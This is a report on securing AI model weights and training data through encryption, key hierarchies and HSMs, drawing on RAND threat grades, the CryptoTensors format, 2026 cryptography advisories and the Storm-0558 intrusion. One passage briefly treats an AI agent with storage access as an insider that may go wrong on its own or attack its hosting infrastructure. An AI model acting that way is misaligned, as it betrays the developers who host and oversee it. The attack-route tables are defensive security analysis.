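# Encryption and decentralised storage as protection for AI training data and model weights

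## What is being protected, and from whom?

An AI developer keeps two kinds of files that other people want to steal: weights and training data. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and the training data is the text, images, code and human-written examples it learns them from. Encryption makes files unreadable to anyone without a secret key. Decentralised storage splits a file into pieces and puts them on machines run by different operators, so that no single operator holds the whole file. The mathematics behind both is decades old, and both suit files that are not in use. Weights are harder to protect this way because a developer that sells access to a model uses them constantly, on many processors, and a processor normally needs the readable numbers to calculate with them.

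### Weights and training data

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. The architecture specifies how the model is built, including the number of layers and the order of the calculations. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Any copy of the weights gives the same results as the original. The owner still has the original after a theft, so the theft may go unnoticed.

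RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, describes how much a thief could save by stealing a model's weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million; both were leading models in 2023. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. He also needs the architecture, but many engineers have to know it, and he might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

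*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model or retrain it for a new purpose without doing any research. But the thief does not get the know-how to build the next model, so the copy loses value as the field advances. This is the main reason to call it worth *nearly* as much as the original. Some thieves may find a copy more useful than the original, because they can remove the restrictions the developer built around the model.

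According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The two statements are compatible if leaks are distinguished from thefts. Both counts exclude any theft that nobody has detected.

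Training data comes as many collections from many sources, and new ones keep arriving. A model's weights, by contrast, are a single artefact, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as something a company can gather onto a few secured servers. RAND left training data out of its 2024 analysis partly because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of it. The rest is the part worth guarding: licensed archives, private code, and examples that specialists wrote to order. Contractors who write or grade those examples have to see them in readable form. Half a dataset is also still useful to a thief, unlike half a model, which is worth very little.

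### How large the files are

A model with one trillion weights, or parameters, takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight and 2 terabytes at 16 bits. Developers already work at this scale. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) includes tests on an internal model with 2 trillion parameters, which would take up 4 terabytes at 16 bits.

Training needs more room than that, because the software also keeps notes on how each weight has been changing. *TierCheck* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic per parameter:

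- 2 bytes for the 16-bit working copy of the weight;
- 12 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy and two running averages that guide the next adjustment.

A full snapshot, called a checkpoint, thus takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. The training software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) stores only 12 bytes per parameter because it omits the 16-bit copy of the weights. Its checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion parameters is 1,863 GiB (about 2 terabytes), of which the weights make up a third. Engineers need the whole checkpoint to resume training after a crash, but a thief who only wants to run the model needs just the weights.

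A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, and the training data for a large model is of roughly the same order of magnitude. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes.

### From the training cluster to the server

Security engineers describe data as at rest when it is stored on a disk or other device, in transit when it moves over a network, and in use when a processor is computing on it in memory. Model weights pass through all three states repeatedly, and most of these transitions leave another copy behind.

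The weights alone of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, need eleven Nvidia B200s, AI processors (GPUs) with about 179 GiB of memory each. Engineers therefore split the model, dividing individual layers among GPUs and placing consecutive layers on different GPUs. They then replicate this setup so that several copies of the model can process different batches of data at once. During training, the weights are in use, and the building holds many complete sets of them, each split into fragments. The weights are also in transit, because the GPUs constantly exchange fragments and corrections.

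Training software periodically saves a checkpoint of the weights to storage, where they are at rest, and old checkpoints accumulate. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways companies lose data, and its examples include checkpoints left over from training and a researcher's forgotten temporary copy. Each of these is a complete model, perhaps slightly worse than the final one, and is probably much less well protected.

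After the main training run, developers usually improve a model by reinforcement learning: the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to improve the scores. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a small run at the data company Snowflake. One of its four eight-GPU machines trained the model, and the other three ran six copies of it on software-engineering tasks. The trainer sent updated weights to these copies over the network. Each iteration took 22.4 minutes on average. The main part of the model has 125 billion parameters, so each running copy held about 250 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits per parameter. Including the trainer's, seven sets of weights were in use across the four machines.

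Two details of their set-up matter for protecting weights. The GPUs were too small to hold the training state, so Yao and He kept much of it in the machine's main memory and streamed it to the GPUs as needed. Guarding only the GPUs would have left the weights in main memory exposed. Each running copy of the model also loaded its own 95 GiB lookup table by default, which made two per machine. Yao and He cut this to one to save memory. Software makes and removes copies to improve speed or save space, and the security team may not know.

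When the model is ready for customers, the developer copies the weights to inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. Each site stores a copy on disk, loads it over a network and keeps it in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that this stage exposes weights differently from training because it is spread across rented processors, shared data centres and distant locations, and because the file stays the same across millions of requests. An attacker who fails once can try again months later for the same file. RAND counts five environments that need protection: training, research on finished models, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations at a customer's site, where a separate organisation runs the model.

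All this copying is routine because the machines' network links are fast. Each machine in Yao and He's run has eight links of 400 gigabits per second. At their full combined rate, a 2-terabyte file would cross in five seconds. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection to the outside world, it would take almost four and a half hours.

### What encryption does

Encryption combines a readable file, the plaintext, with a secret key to produce ciphertext, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key. AES-256, a standard cipher for bulk data, uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key however large the file is. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, far too many for any computer to try.

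A sensible thief will therefore try to steal the 32-byte key, or wait for the owner to decrypt the file, rather than attack the ciphertext. RAND makes this point about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power consumption, radio emissions or timing. Many experts think these attacks are far too slow to extract a whole model, but they can extract a key.

AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same key encrypts and decrypts. It is fast enough for terabytes of data, but the sender and receiver must first share the secret key. Public-key encryption avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Public-key methods are much slower, so two machines typically use them only to agree on a fresh symmetric key, then encrypt the weights with that key. Key pairs also make digital signatures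 possible. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

An attacker who cannot read an encrypted file may still be able to change it, and altering a model's ciphertext could ruin the model. Authenticated encryption guards against this by attaching a short tag calculated with the secret key. On decryption, the software checks the tag and rejects the file if even one bit has changed. The tag alone does not catch an attacker who replaces the file with last month's version, because that version's tag is still valid. Good schemes also mix in a number that never repeats under the same key. Without it, encrypting the same data twice would give the same result, and an observer could see the repetition.

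None of this helps while the processor is at work. To multiply by a weight, an ordinary GPU needs that weight as plaintext.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

Whether a defence is good enough depends on who is attacking. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and pairs each grade with a security level meant to stop attackers of that grade. Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it.

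| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access |
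| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each budget covers one operation and excludes what the attacker spent earlier. This matters most for the most capable attackers. A zero-day, a software flaw its maker does not yet know about, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, but a state that already has a stock of them can use another at little extra cost. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that such a country cares about most.

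RAND then lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories, and reports that attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. Four categories are familiar computer intrusion:

- running unauthorised code, usually through a flaw in software;
- compromising existing credentials, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password;
- undermining the access control system itself, for instance by breaking its cryptography;
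- bypassing the security system altogether, through a misconfigured server or a forgotten copy.

A fifth category covers AI-specific attacks, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or trying to reconstruct a model from its answers. The remaining four require more than remote hacking. "Nontrivial access to data or networks" includes wiretaps, side channels and ways into machines with no internet connection. Unauthorised physical access ranges from leaving a USB stick in a car park to a military takeover, and RAND cites the armed soldiers who broke into data centres during Myanmar's 2021 coup. Supply chain attacks go through the companies that provide equipment, code or services. Human intelligence includes bribery, extortion and training a spy to apply for a job.

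Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss all eight. These ratings are rounded summaries of the opinions of experts, who mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed considerably about states. Several experts with a national-security background told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public, which suggests that estimates based on public cases are too low.

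### Position as well as budget

Ranking attackers only by their resources hides whether they already have access to the system, which matters a great deal for encryption. RAND puts a crime syndicate and a disgruntled researcher in the same grade because defending against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. Encrypting a disk may stop the syndicate but not the researcher, because the system routinely decrypts the disk for the researcher's work.

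An outside thief starts with no access and usually works remotely. The thief has to break in, reach either a readable copy or a decryption key, and get the file out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes the thief has already broken into the model server but still has to send an enormous file out over its network. Compressing the file makes this easier.

RAND's scale has no separate grade for the operator of a rented cloud or data centre, though RAND lists vendors with access to a company's information among the ways attackers could get in. The operator's staff manage the storage and network and can physically open the machines. A developer who rents those machines therefore depends on the honesty of everyone with that access, and on the operator's ability to refuse a government's demands.

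Insiders are those who already have permission to access a system, including employees, contractors and, increasingly, software. An AI agent that can read a company's storage counts as an insider here, whether it goes wrong by itself or an outsider manipulates it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. The specialists ranked studying attacks by AI systems on their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness.

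A state can occupy all of these positions at once. It can break in from outside, pressure a cloud operator, tamper with hardware on its way to the customer, and recruit an insider. RAND notes that recruiters need not admit whom they work for. They can tell an employee who believes the company is too secretive that they represent a transparency campaign, and he may help them without learning that he works for a foreign government. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state; a company would find it much harder to prevent theft by its own government.

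The table shows how each of these four attackers could reach data in each of its three states. Each cell gives the attacker's most likely way to get weights or training data in plaintext if the developer has added no special protection.

| Attacker | At rest | In transit | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | Stolen password, misconfigured storage, forgotten checkpoint, discarded disk | Tapping an unencrypted connection | Breaking into a server and reading its memory |
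| Cloud or data-centre operator | Direct access to disks and backups | Control of the network equipment | Administrator's control of the machine; physical access to its memory |
| Insider | Permission to read the file, or to use its key | Starting a transfer that looks like normal work | Running code on machines that hold the weights; seeing training data on screen |
| State that recruits insiders | Any route above, plus pressure on suppliers | Interception at the level of national networks | Any route above, plus altered hardware and unknown software flaws |

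## What does encrypting stored and transmitted files protect against?

Encrypting weights and training data makes a stolen disk, a stolen backup or a recording of network traffic useless to anyone who lacks the key. It does little against someone who controls a machine with access to the key. AES-256, the cipher that encrypts the data itself, looks secure. The public-key methods used to exchange keys over networks are in more doubt than they were a year ago, because in 2026 AI companies found still-undisclosed weaknesses that probably affect some of them.

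### How software encrypts a weight file

The usual method is envelope encryption, which uses one key for the file and a second key to protect the first. For a 2-terabyte weight file it works like this:

1. Software cuts the file into chunks. GCM, the most common way of using AES with an authentication tag, can encrypt at most about 64 GiB in one go, so the file needs at least 30 chunks. In practice it usually has many more, so that programs can load parts of it separately.
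2. The software generates a random 256-bit data key, either one for the whole file or one per chunk.
3. For each chunk it picks an initialisation vector (IV), the number that must never repeat under the same key. AES encrypts a counter that starts from the IV, which produces a long stream of random-looking bytes. The software combines this stream with the chunk, bit by bit, and calculates a 16-byte tag over the result.
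4. It encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key and stores the wrapped data key next to the ciphertext.
5. It erases the readable data key and, if the engineers are careful, the original file.

To open the file, a program has to get the data key unwrapped, check each chunk's tag and decrypt the chunk. The developer can replace the master key by re-wrapping the 32-byte data key instead of re-encrypting the two-terabyte file. But anyone who kept the old data key can still read the old ciphertext.

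The rule about IVs matters a lot for checkpoints. If software reuses an IV and key for two successive checkpoints, it encrypts both with the same stream of bytes. A thief can cancel out that stream by combining the two ciphertexts, which leaves the difference between two nearly identical sets of weights. The reuse also helps an attacker forge tags. Each tag covers only its own chunk, so an attacker could also swap or drop chunks unless the software authenticates their positions.

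A thief who pulls the disk out of a server gets ciphertext, wrapped keys and perhaps file names and sizes. He can destroy the data but not read it. Disk encryption alone does not protect backups, because the operating system decrypts files before the backup program reads them. The backup therefore contains plaintext unless someone encrypts it separately. With file encryption, the backup program copies the ciphertext.

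Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, is the standard protection for data in transit. It encrypts everything two machines send each other, but someone tapping the line can still see which machines are communicating, when, and how much they send. For example, a training cluster that sends two terabytes to several data centres on the same day is probably distributing a new model.

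### CryptoTensors

Many developers store weights in Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face. A Safetensors file has a readable header that lists the name, shape and position of every tensor (a table of weights, such as one matrix in one layer), and a body that holds the numbers. A program can therefore read the header and load only the tensors it needs, which would be impossible if the whole file were one encrypted block.

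*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the header readable and encrypts each tensor separately, with its own data key and IV. The header holds the wrapped data keys, the IVs, the tags and access rules, such as which devices may load the model. A digital signature covers the whole header, so nobody can change the rules undetected. When a program opens the file, it verifies the signature, checks the rules that apply locally and requests the master key from a remote key service. The service checks the signature and its own rules before releasing the key.

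Encryption added only 178 kilobytes to a model with 32 billion parameters, which takes up about 61 GiB. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, the encrypted model took 112 seconds to load instead of 7.6. Across six models, the encrypted versions took between 6 and 20 times as long to load. Once the model was running, it produced text within about 3% of its normal speed.

The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice than these ratios suggest. Zhu and colleagues stored the files on an ordinary hard disk, which could not deliver 61 GiB in 7.6 seconds, so the operating system had presumably kept a copy in memory from an earlier run. On a first load, both versions would have to wait for the disk. When they timed one 300 MiB tensor, AES decryption took only 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and the library spent nearly all the rest copying data within memory. At these speeds, a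 single process would need about six minutes to decrypt two terabytes and about 44 minutes to do everything the prototype does. A real service would divide the work among many processes.

The design assumes that an attacker has the file but not the keys, and that everyone can trust the key service. Even then, the readable header exposes the name and shape of every tensor, which is much of the architecture that a thief of the weights would otherwise have to work out. Zhu and colleagues also let users save time by encrypting only some tensors, and suggest protecting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts. They found that encrypting a tenth of the tensors adds about 5% to the time needed to save a file, but they did not test what a thief could do with the unencrypted nine tenths.

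The bigger gap is that the format controls who can open a file but not what authorised users do with it afterwards. The key service sends the customer's machine the master key, which opens every tensor in the file. The library then keeps the decrypted tensors in memory, and its ordinary save command writes an unencrypted file unless the user asks for encryption. A customer who can load the model can therefore also save a readable copy.

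According to Zhu and colleagues, one alternative, Tensorizer from the cloud company CoreWeave, encrypts weights in chunks but uses its own format and has limited key management. They say two others, Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML, support encrypted models only in their own software.

### Training data is harder to encrypt well

A server reads a weight file once, when it starts. Training software, by contrast, shuffles the examples in its training data, and hundreds of machines fetch different ones from across the collection at the same time. A machine that needs a 4-kilobyte example from a 1-gigabyte chunk has to read the whole gigabyte to check the chunk's authentication tag. Engineers can make the chunks smaller, or load a large chunk and shuffle the examples within it.

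Small chunks add little storage, since an IV and a tag together take 28 bytes, but they use up more IVs. GCM's usual limit is 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) randomly chosen IVs per key. A 10-terabyte collection in 4-kilobyte chunks needs 2.4 billion, so encrypting it twice under one key would exceed the limit. Encrypting each document separately also exposes its length, which a thief could compare with the lengths of known documents to guess what is in the collection.

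Giving each source its own data key solves the IV problem and also lets the developer destroy that key when the source's licence expires, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on forgotten backups. But a training run uses all the sources, so the training cluster needs all the keys. Cleaning the data also requires plaintext, because programs that remove duplicates or convert text into tokens have to read the documents. These programs write new files that someone must remember to encrypt. Training leaves behind stray checkpoints of the weights in much the same way, but more people and programs usually handle the data.

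### When a second layer helps

A developer may encrypt the disk, the file and the network connection. These measures mostly protect against different attackers, so a single attacker may not have to get past all three.

| Layer | Where decryption happens | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | In the drive or the operating system | Someone who removes a disk from a machine | Anyone who can read files on the running machine |
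| File encryption | In the program that loads the file | A storage administrator or backup thief without the data key | Anyone who controls that program or can request the key |
| Transport encryption | At each end of the connection | Someone tapping the line | Anyone who controls either end |

On a running inference server, all three layers of encryption are open. The operating system has unlocked the disk, the loading program has the data key, and the encrypted connection ends inside the machine. An intruder with full administrator rights there does not have to defeat each layer in turn.

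A second layer of protection helps much less when the same failure can defeat both layers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two layers has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 1% of years. If half of each layer's risk comes from one administrator account that can unlock both, they both fail in about 5.3% of years, so the second layer roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth. Getting close to 1% requires separate keys, software and people for each layer. For example, the storage team has no right to request data keys, the team that runs the key service cannot read the storage, and disk and file encryption use separate code so that one bug does not open both. Each extra key also gives the developer another key to lose, and losing a key means losing the file.

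Encrypting a file with two ciphers, each with its own 256-bit key, adds much less security than the combined key length suggests. Suppose an attacker knows a little of the plaintext, such as a standard file header. The attacker can encrypt it with every possible first key and store the results, then decrypt the matching ciphertext with every possible second key and look for a result that is already stored. This "meet-in-the-middle" attack takes about 2<sup>257</sup> operations, plus some checking to rule out chance matches, while guessing a single 512-bit key would take up to 2<sup>512</sup> guesses. By this measure, the second cipher adds one bit of security instead of 256. This attack is why engineers in the 1990s replaced the old 56-bit DES cipher with triple DES instead of double DES.

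For AES-256 the point is theoretical, because nobody could perform 2<sup>256</sup> operations or store that many results. The better reason to use two ciphers is that one might turn out to be flawed. If their keys are independent, an attacker who breaks one cipher must still break the other. But if the same master key wraps both data keys, anyone who steals that key can decrypt both layers.

### The plaintext in memory

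Once a model is loaded, its weights are back in plaintext, as the measurements of CryptoTensors show. The 32-billion-parameter model occupied 61.57 GiB of accelerator memory whether or not its file was encrypted, and decryption finished before the model produced its first word. Anyone who can read that memory can copy the weights without decrypting the file. Protecting that memory takes special hardware, which relies on its own assumptions.

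### Quantum computers and recorded traffic

A large enough quantum computer would break today's common public-key methods. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve methods rely on the difficulty of a related problem. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, solves both problems efficiently on a quantum computer. No large enough machine exists yet, and predictions of when one will be built vary widely.

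AES has no such weakness. The best known general quantum attack is Grover's algorithm, which searches a set of keys in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. It reduces the search for an AES-256 key from 2<sup>256</sup> steps to about 2<sup>128</sup>, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Using a million machines would cut that time only by a factor of a thousand.

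A stolen disk stays unreadable if AES both encrypts the file and wraps its keys. A recorded TLS connection may become readable, because its AES key comes from a public-key exchange at the start. Someone who can break that exchange gets the key and can read everything that followed. An attacker who cannot break it yet can record the traffic and wait, which is called a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack.

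Encrypting the weights before sending them helps, because an attacker who breaks TLS then gets only more ciphertext. But the recipient also needs the key. If a key service sends it over a second connection that uses the same vulnerable key exchange, an attacker who recorded both connections can break both with the same attack and decrypt the weights.

How much an AI developer should worry about a long wait depends on how long the data keeps its value. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher at Columbia University, points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, and that most people do not. Weights lose value quickly, so a model recorded today would be worth little to a competitor in 2046. Some training data keeps its value for longer. Medical records stay private for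 a patient's lifetime, and private source code can remain in use for decades.

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for these methods in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Many systems use a hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, which combines an older elliptic-curve key exchange with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. The second layer helps here because the two methods rest on different mathematics.

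### Weaknesses found with AI

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, and the other targeted a shortened version of AES. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds (10 in AES-128, 14 in AES-256), and cryptographers measure their progress by how many rounds they can break. The new attack works on seven rounds of AES-128. It is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor but still needs an impractical amount of data encrypted at the attacker's request, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

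The cryptographer JP Aumasson thinks ciphers like AES will hold. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) argues that public-key methods have a clean mathematical structure that an attacker can exploit, whereas the designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately remove it. Researchers have also spent thousands of hours attacking these ciphers, mostly without success. Aumasson finds it significant that the model found nothing stronger against AES. That is decent evidence about one model in July but weaker evidence about later ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since made further discoveries with unreleased models.

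Those discoveries became public in outline on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately reported findings that affect some cryptography in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

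Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software patch that keeps the same algorithm will not remove them. The companies wrote that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that there is no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. At least some of those systems therefore still depend on the older methods.

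Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, tried to infer what the NSA left out. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* compares the algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for with those it still accepts. The NSA accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys and the larger elliptic curves P-384 and P-521, but not P-256 or Ed25519, which both use 256-bit curves. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA reported no leap in quantum hardware.

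This careful inference has some support. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) relays a report from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use the word "broken" more loosely than most people, and an attack can count as a break even if it needs far too much computing power to run. There is less agreement about RSA. Bellovin takes the NSA's continued acceptance of it as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who says his company was briefed and advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Soghoian says those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

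If Valsorda is right, a "harvest now, decrypt later" attacker could decrypt recorded weights while they are still valuable. P-256 and X25519 protect most connections that do not yet use post-quantum methods. Signatures would matter too. Zhu and colleagues signed their test files with Ed25519, and an attacker who could forge those signatures might rewrite the access rules in a stolen file and then ask the key service for the master key. The format allows other signature methods, so this would be fairly easy to fix.

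Neither company has said that AES-256 is safe, but there is good indirect evidence that it is. Everyone who was briefed recommends replacing public-key methods, which would not fix a flaw in AES. Doubts about ML-KEM arose on 30 November, when Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind it. Bellovin judges that exploiting the result would take a quantum computer larger than the universe, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards after assessing Anthropic's work. Anthropic and OpenAI say the result is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

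### What governments recommend

The main guidance on model weights is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), in which the NSA, CISA and allied agencies tell organisations to encrypt weights, outputs and logs at rest and to keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. They recommend the latest version of TLS for data in transit, and digital signatures and checksums to confirm where files came from. They also suggest encrypting Safetensors files to protect both secrecy and integrity, though encryption protects integrity only if it includes an authentication tag. For training data, *AI Data Security* (May 2025), from the same group of agencies, recommends AES-256 encryption and quantum-resistant signatures on datasets.

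RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, which is advice from a research institute, not a government, has a similar list. It adds that companies should keep weights on secure servers, not local devices, and limit access by role. Limiting access reduces the number of insiders for whom the system will decrypt the file.

The 2024 guidance on TLS now needs an addition, because a developer can follow it fully and still send weights over a connection that Valsorda would consider unsafe. The latest version, TLS 1.3, can still use an elliptic-curve key exchange on its own. He advises moving key exchange to a hybrid of elliptic-curve and ML-KEM first, because traffic that has already been recorded cannot be protected later. The NSA used to discourage hybrids but now permits this one. Signatures and certificates come next, and they are harder to replace because an attacker can keep impersonating a server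 until its clients stop trusting every vulnerable certificate. NIST has told organisations to start with high-risk and critical systems, which for an AI developer would include the connections that carry weights between data centres and those that deliver the keys.

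## Who holds the keys?

Encryption reduces the problem of guarding terabytes of weights to guarding a 32-byte key. A thief with a copy of the encrypted file can either steal the key or trick a system authorised to use it into decrypting the file. Hardware security modules (HSMs) make stealing the key very difficult, but they do much less to prevent the trick. In the best-documented failures, the system accepted the intruder's credentials as genuine.

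An encryption key is easier to lock away than a large file, but also easier to smuggle out. A two-terabyte file takes hours to send over an ordinary company connection, while a 256-bit key fits in 64 typed characters and can leak through an email, a log file or a photograph. Companies also guard ciphertext less carefully than plaintext, so a thief who has the key may find the encrypted file in a forgotten backup.

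### From the root key to the file

Encrypting the data key with a master key still leaves the master key to protect. The cryptographer Adi Shamir wrote in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) that "further encryptions change the problem rather than solve it". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains in its documentation that a company can add as many layers of encryption as it likes, but the top key, called the root key, must stay in plaintext.

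The root key is usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM). The HSMs behind AWS's key service generate root keys internally and never release them unencrypted. They meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for such devices. According to AWS, the service stores idle keys encrypted under a key that belongs to the HSM. The unencrypted root key exists only in the HSM's memory, and only while the HSM processes a request.

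With a hierarchy like this, an inference server that loads an encrypted model goes through five steps:

1. The server proves its identity to the company's login system, which issues a signed token that expires after, say, an hour.
2. The server reads the wrapped data key stored with the weights and sends it to the key service along with the token.
3. The key service checks the token's signature and the policy attached to the root key, which lists who may do what.
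4. The HSM unwraps the data key. The service returns it over an encrypted connection and logs the request.
5. The server decrypts the weights into memory and erases the data key.

The data key has to leave the HSM because the HSM cannot process the file. AWS's service encrypts at most 4,096 bytes per request, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. Some systems add a middle layer to reduce the number of requests. In one design from AWS, software uses a "branch key" and 16 random bytes to derive a fresh wrapping key for each data key. The drawback is that the branch key, which is used to derive all of those wrapping keys, sits in ordinary memory.

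Engineers then have to maintain the key hierarchy. Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. When the root key changes, the HSM re-wraps the data keys internally, so nobody sees them. Revocation means withdrawing permission immediately, which works well against a stolen token because the key service can reject it, but not against a stolen data key.

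Audit logs record who asked for which key and when. The logs for model weights should be fairly easy to check, since a server needs the data key only when it loads the model. If three servers restarted today and the log shows ten requests, someone should find out why.

### Permission without possession

A hardware security module (HSM) will unwrap a data key for anyone with valid credentials. An intruder on an inference server therefore doesn't need to attack the HSM and can send the same request that the server sends whenever it starts. The intruder can then decrypt the model weights without ever having the root key.

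Policies can narrow this gap. AWS lets customers set separate permissions for managing a key and for each type of operation that uses it. A training job, for example, needs new data keys throughout training to save checkpoints, but needs to open an old checkpoint only after a crash. A policy could let the job request new data keys but allow only a separate recovery program to open old checkpoints. Some key services go further and release a key only to hardware that can prove which software it is running.

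How much damage a theft does, and how the owner can stop it, depends on what the thief took:

| Stolen item | What the thief can do | How the owner responds |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | Read any copy of that file's ciphertext | Re-encrypt the file; copies already taken stay readable |
| Token or password that permits decryption | Request data keys until it expires | Revoke it and look in the logs for what it opened |
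| Key that signs tokens | Impersonate any user or program that the key covers | Replace the key and reject every token it signed |
| Root key | Unwrap every data key under it, with no log entry | Replace the root key and every data key, then re-encrypt every file |

### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key for signing access tokens to read mailboxes at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

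Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff rotated these keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped rotating them after a rotation contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no system to alert staff to the age of active keys. A separate flaw made the business email service accept tokens signed with the consumer key. Regular rotation would have made the key useless by 2023, and the group could not have reached government mailboxes without the flaw.

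The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, through an alert it had written for unusual mailbox access. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft initially suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the intruder had obtained the key, including a disloyal employee and a secret quantum computer.

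In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It later found no dump that contained the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs that might have shown this.

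The Board recommends that cloud companies rotate keys automatically, for example every month, and limit each key to one customer where possible. It also recommends storing keys in isolated systems such as HSMs, though it accepts that ordinary HSMs may be inadequate for the largest services. It wants companies to keep access logs while a key is active and for at least two years afterwards. It also suggests that they record every token they issue and check that record whenever someone presents a token. This check would help even after a key is stolen, because a forged token would not be in the record.

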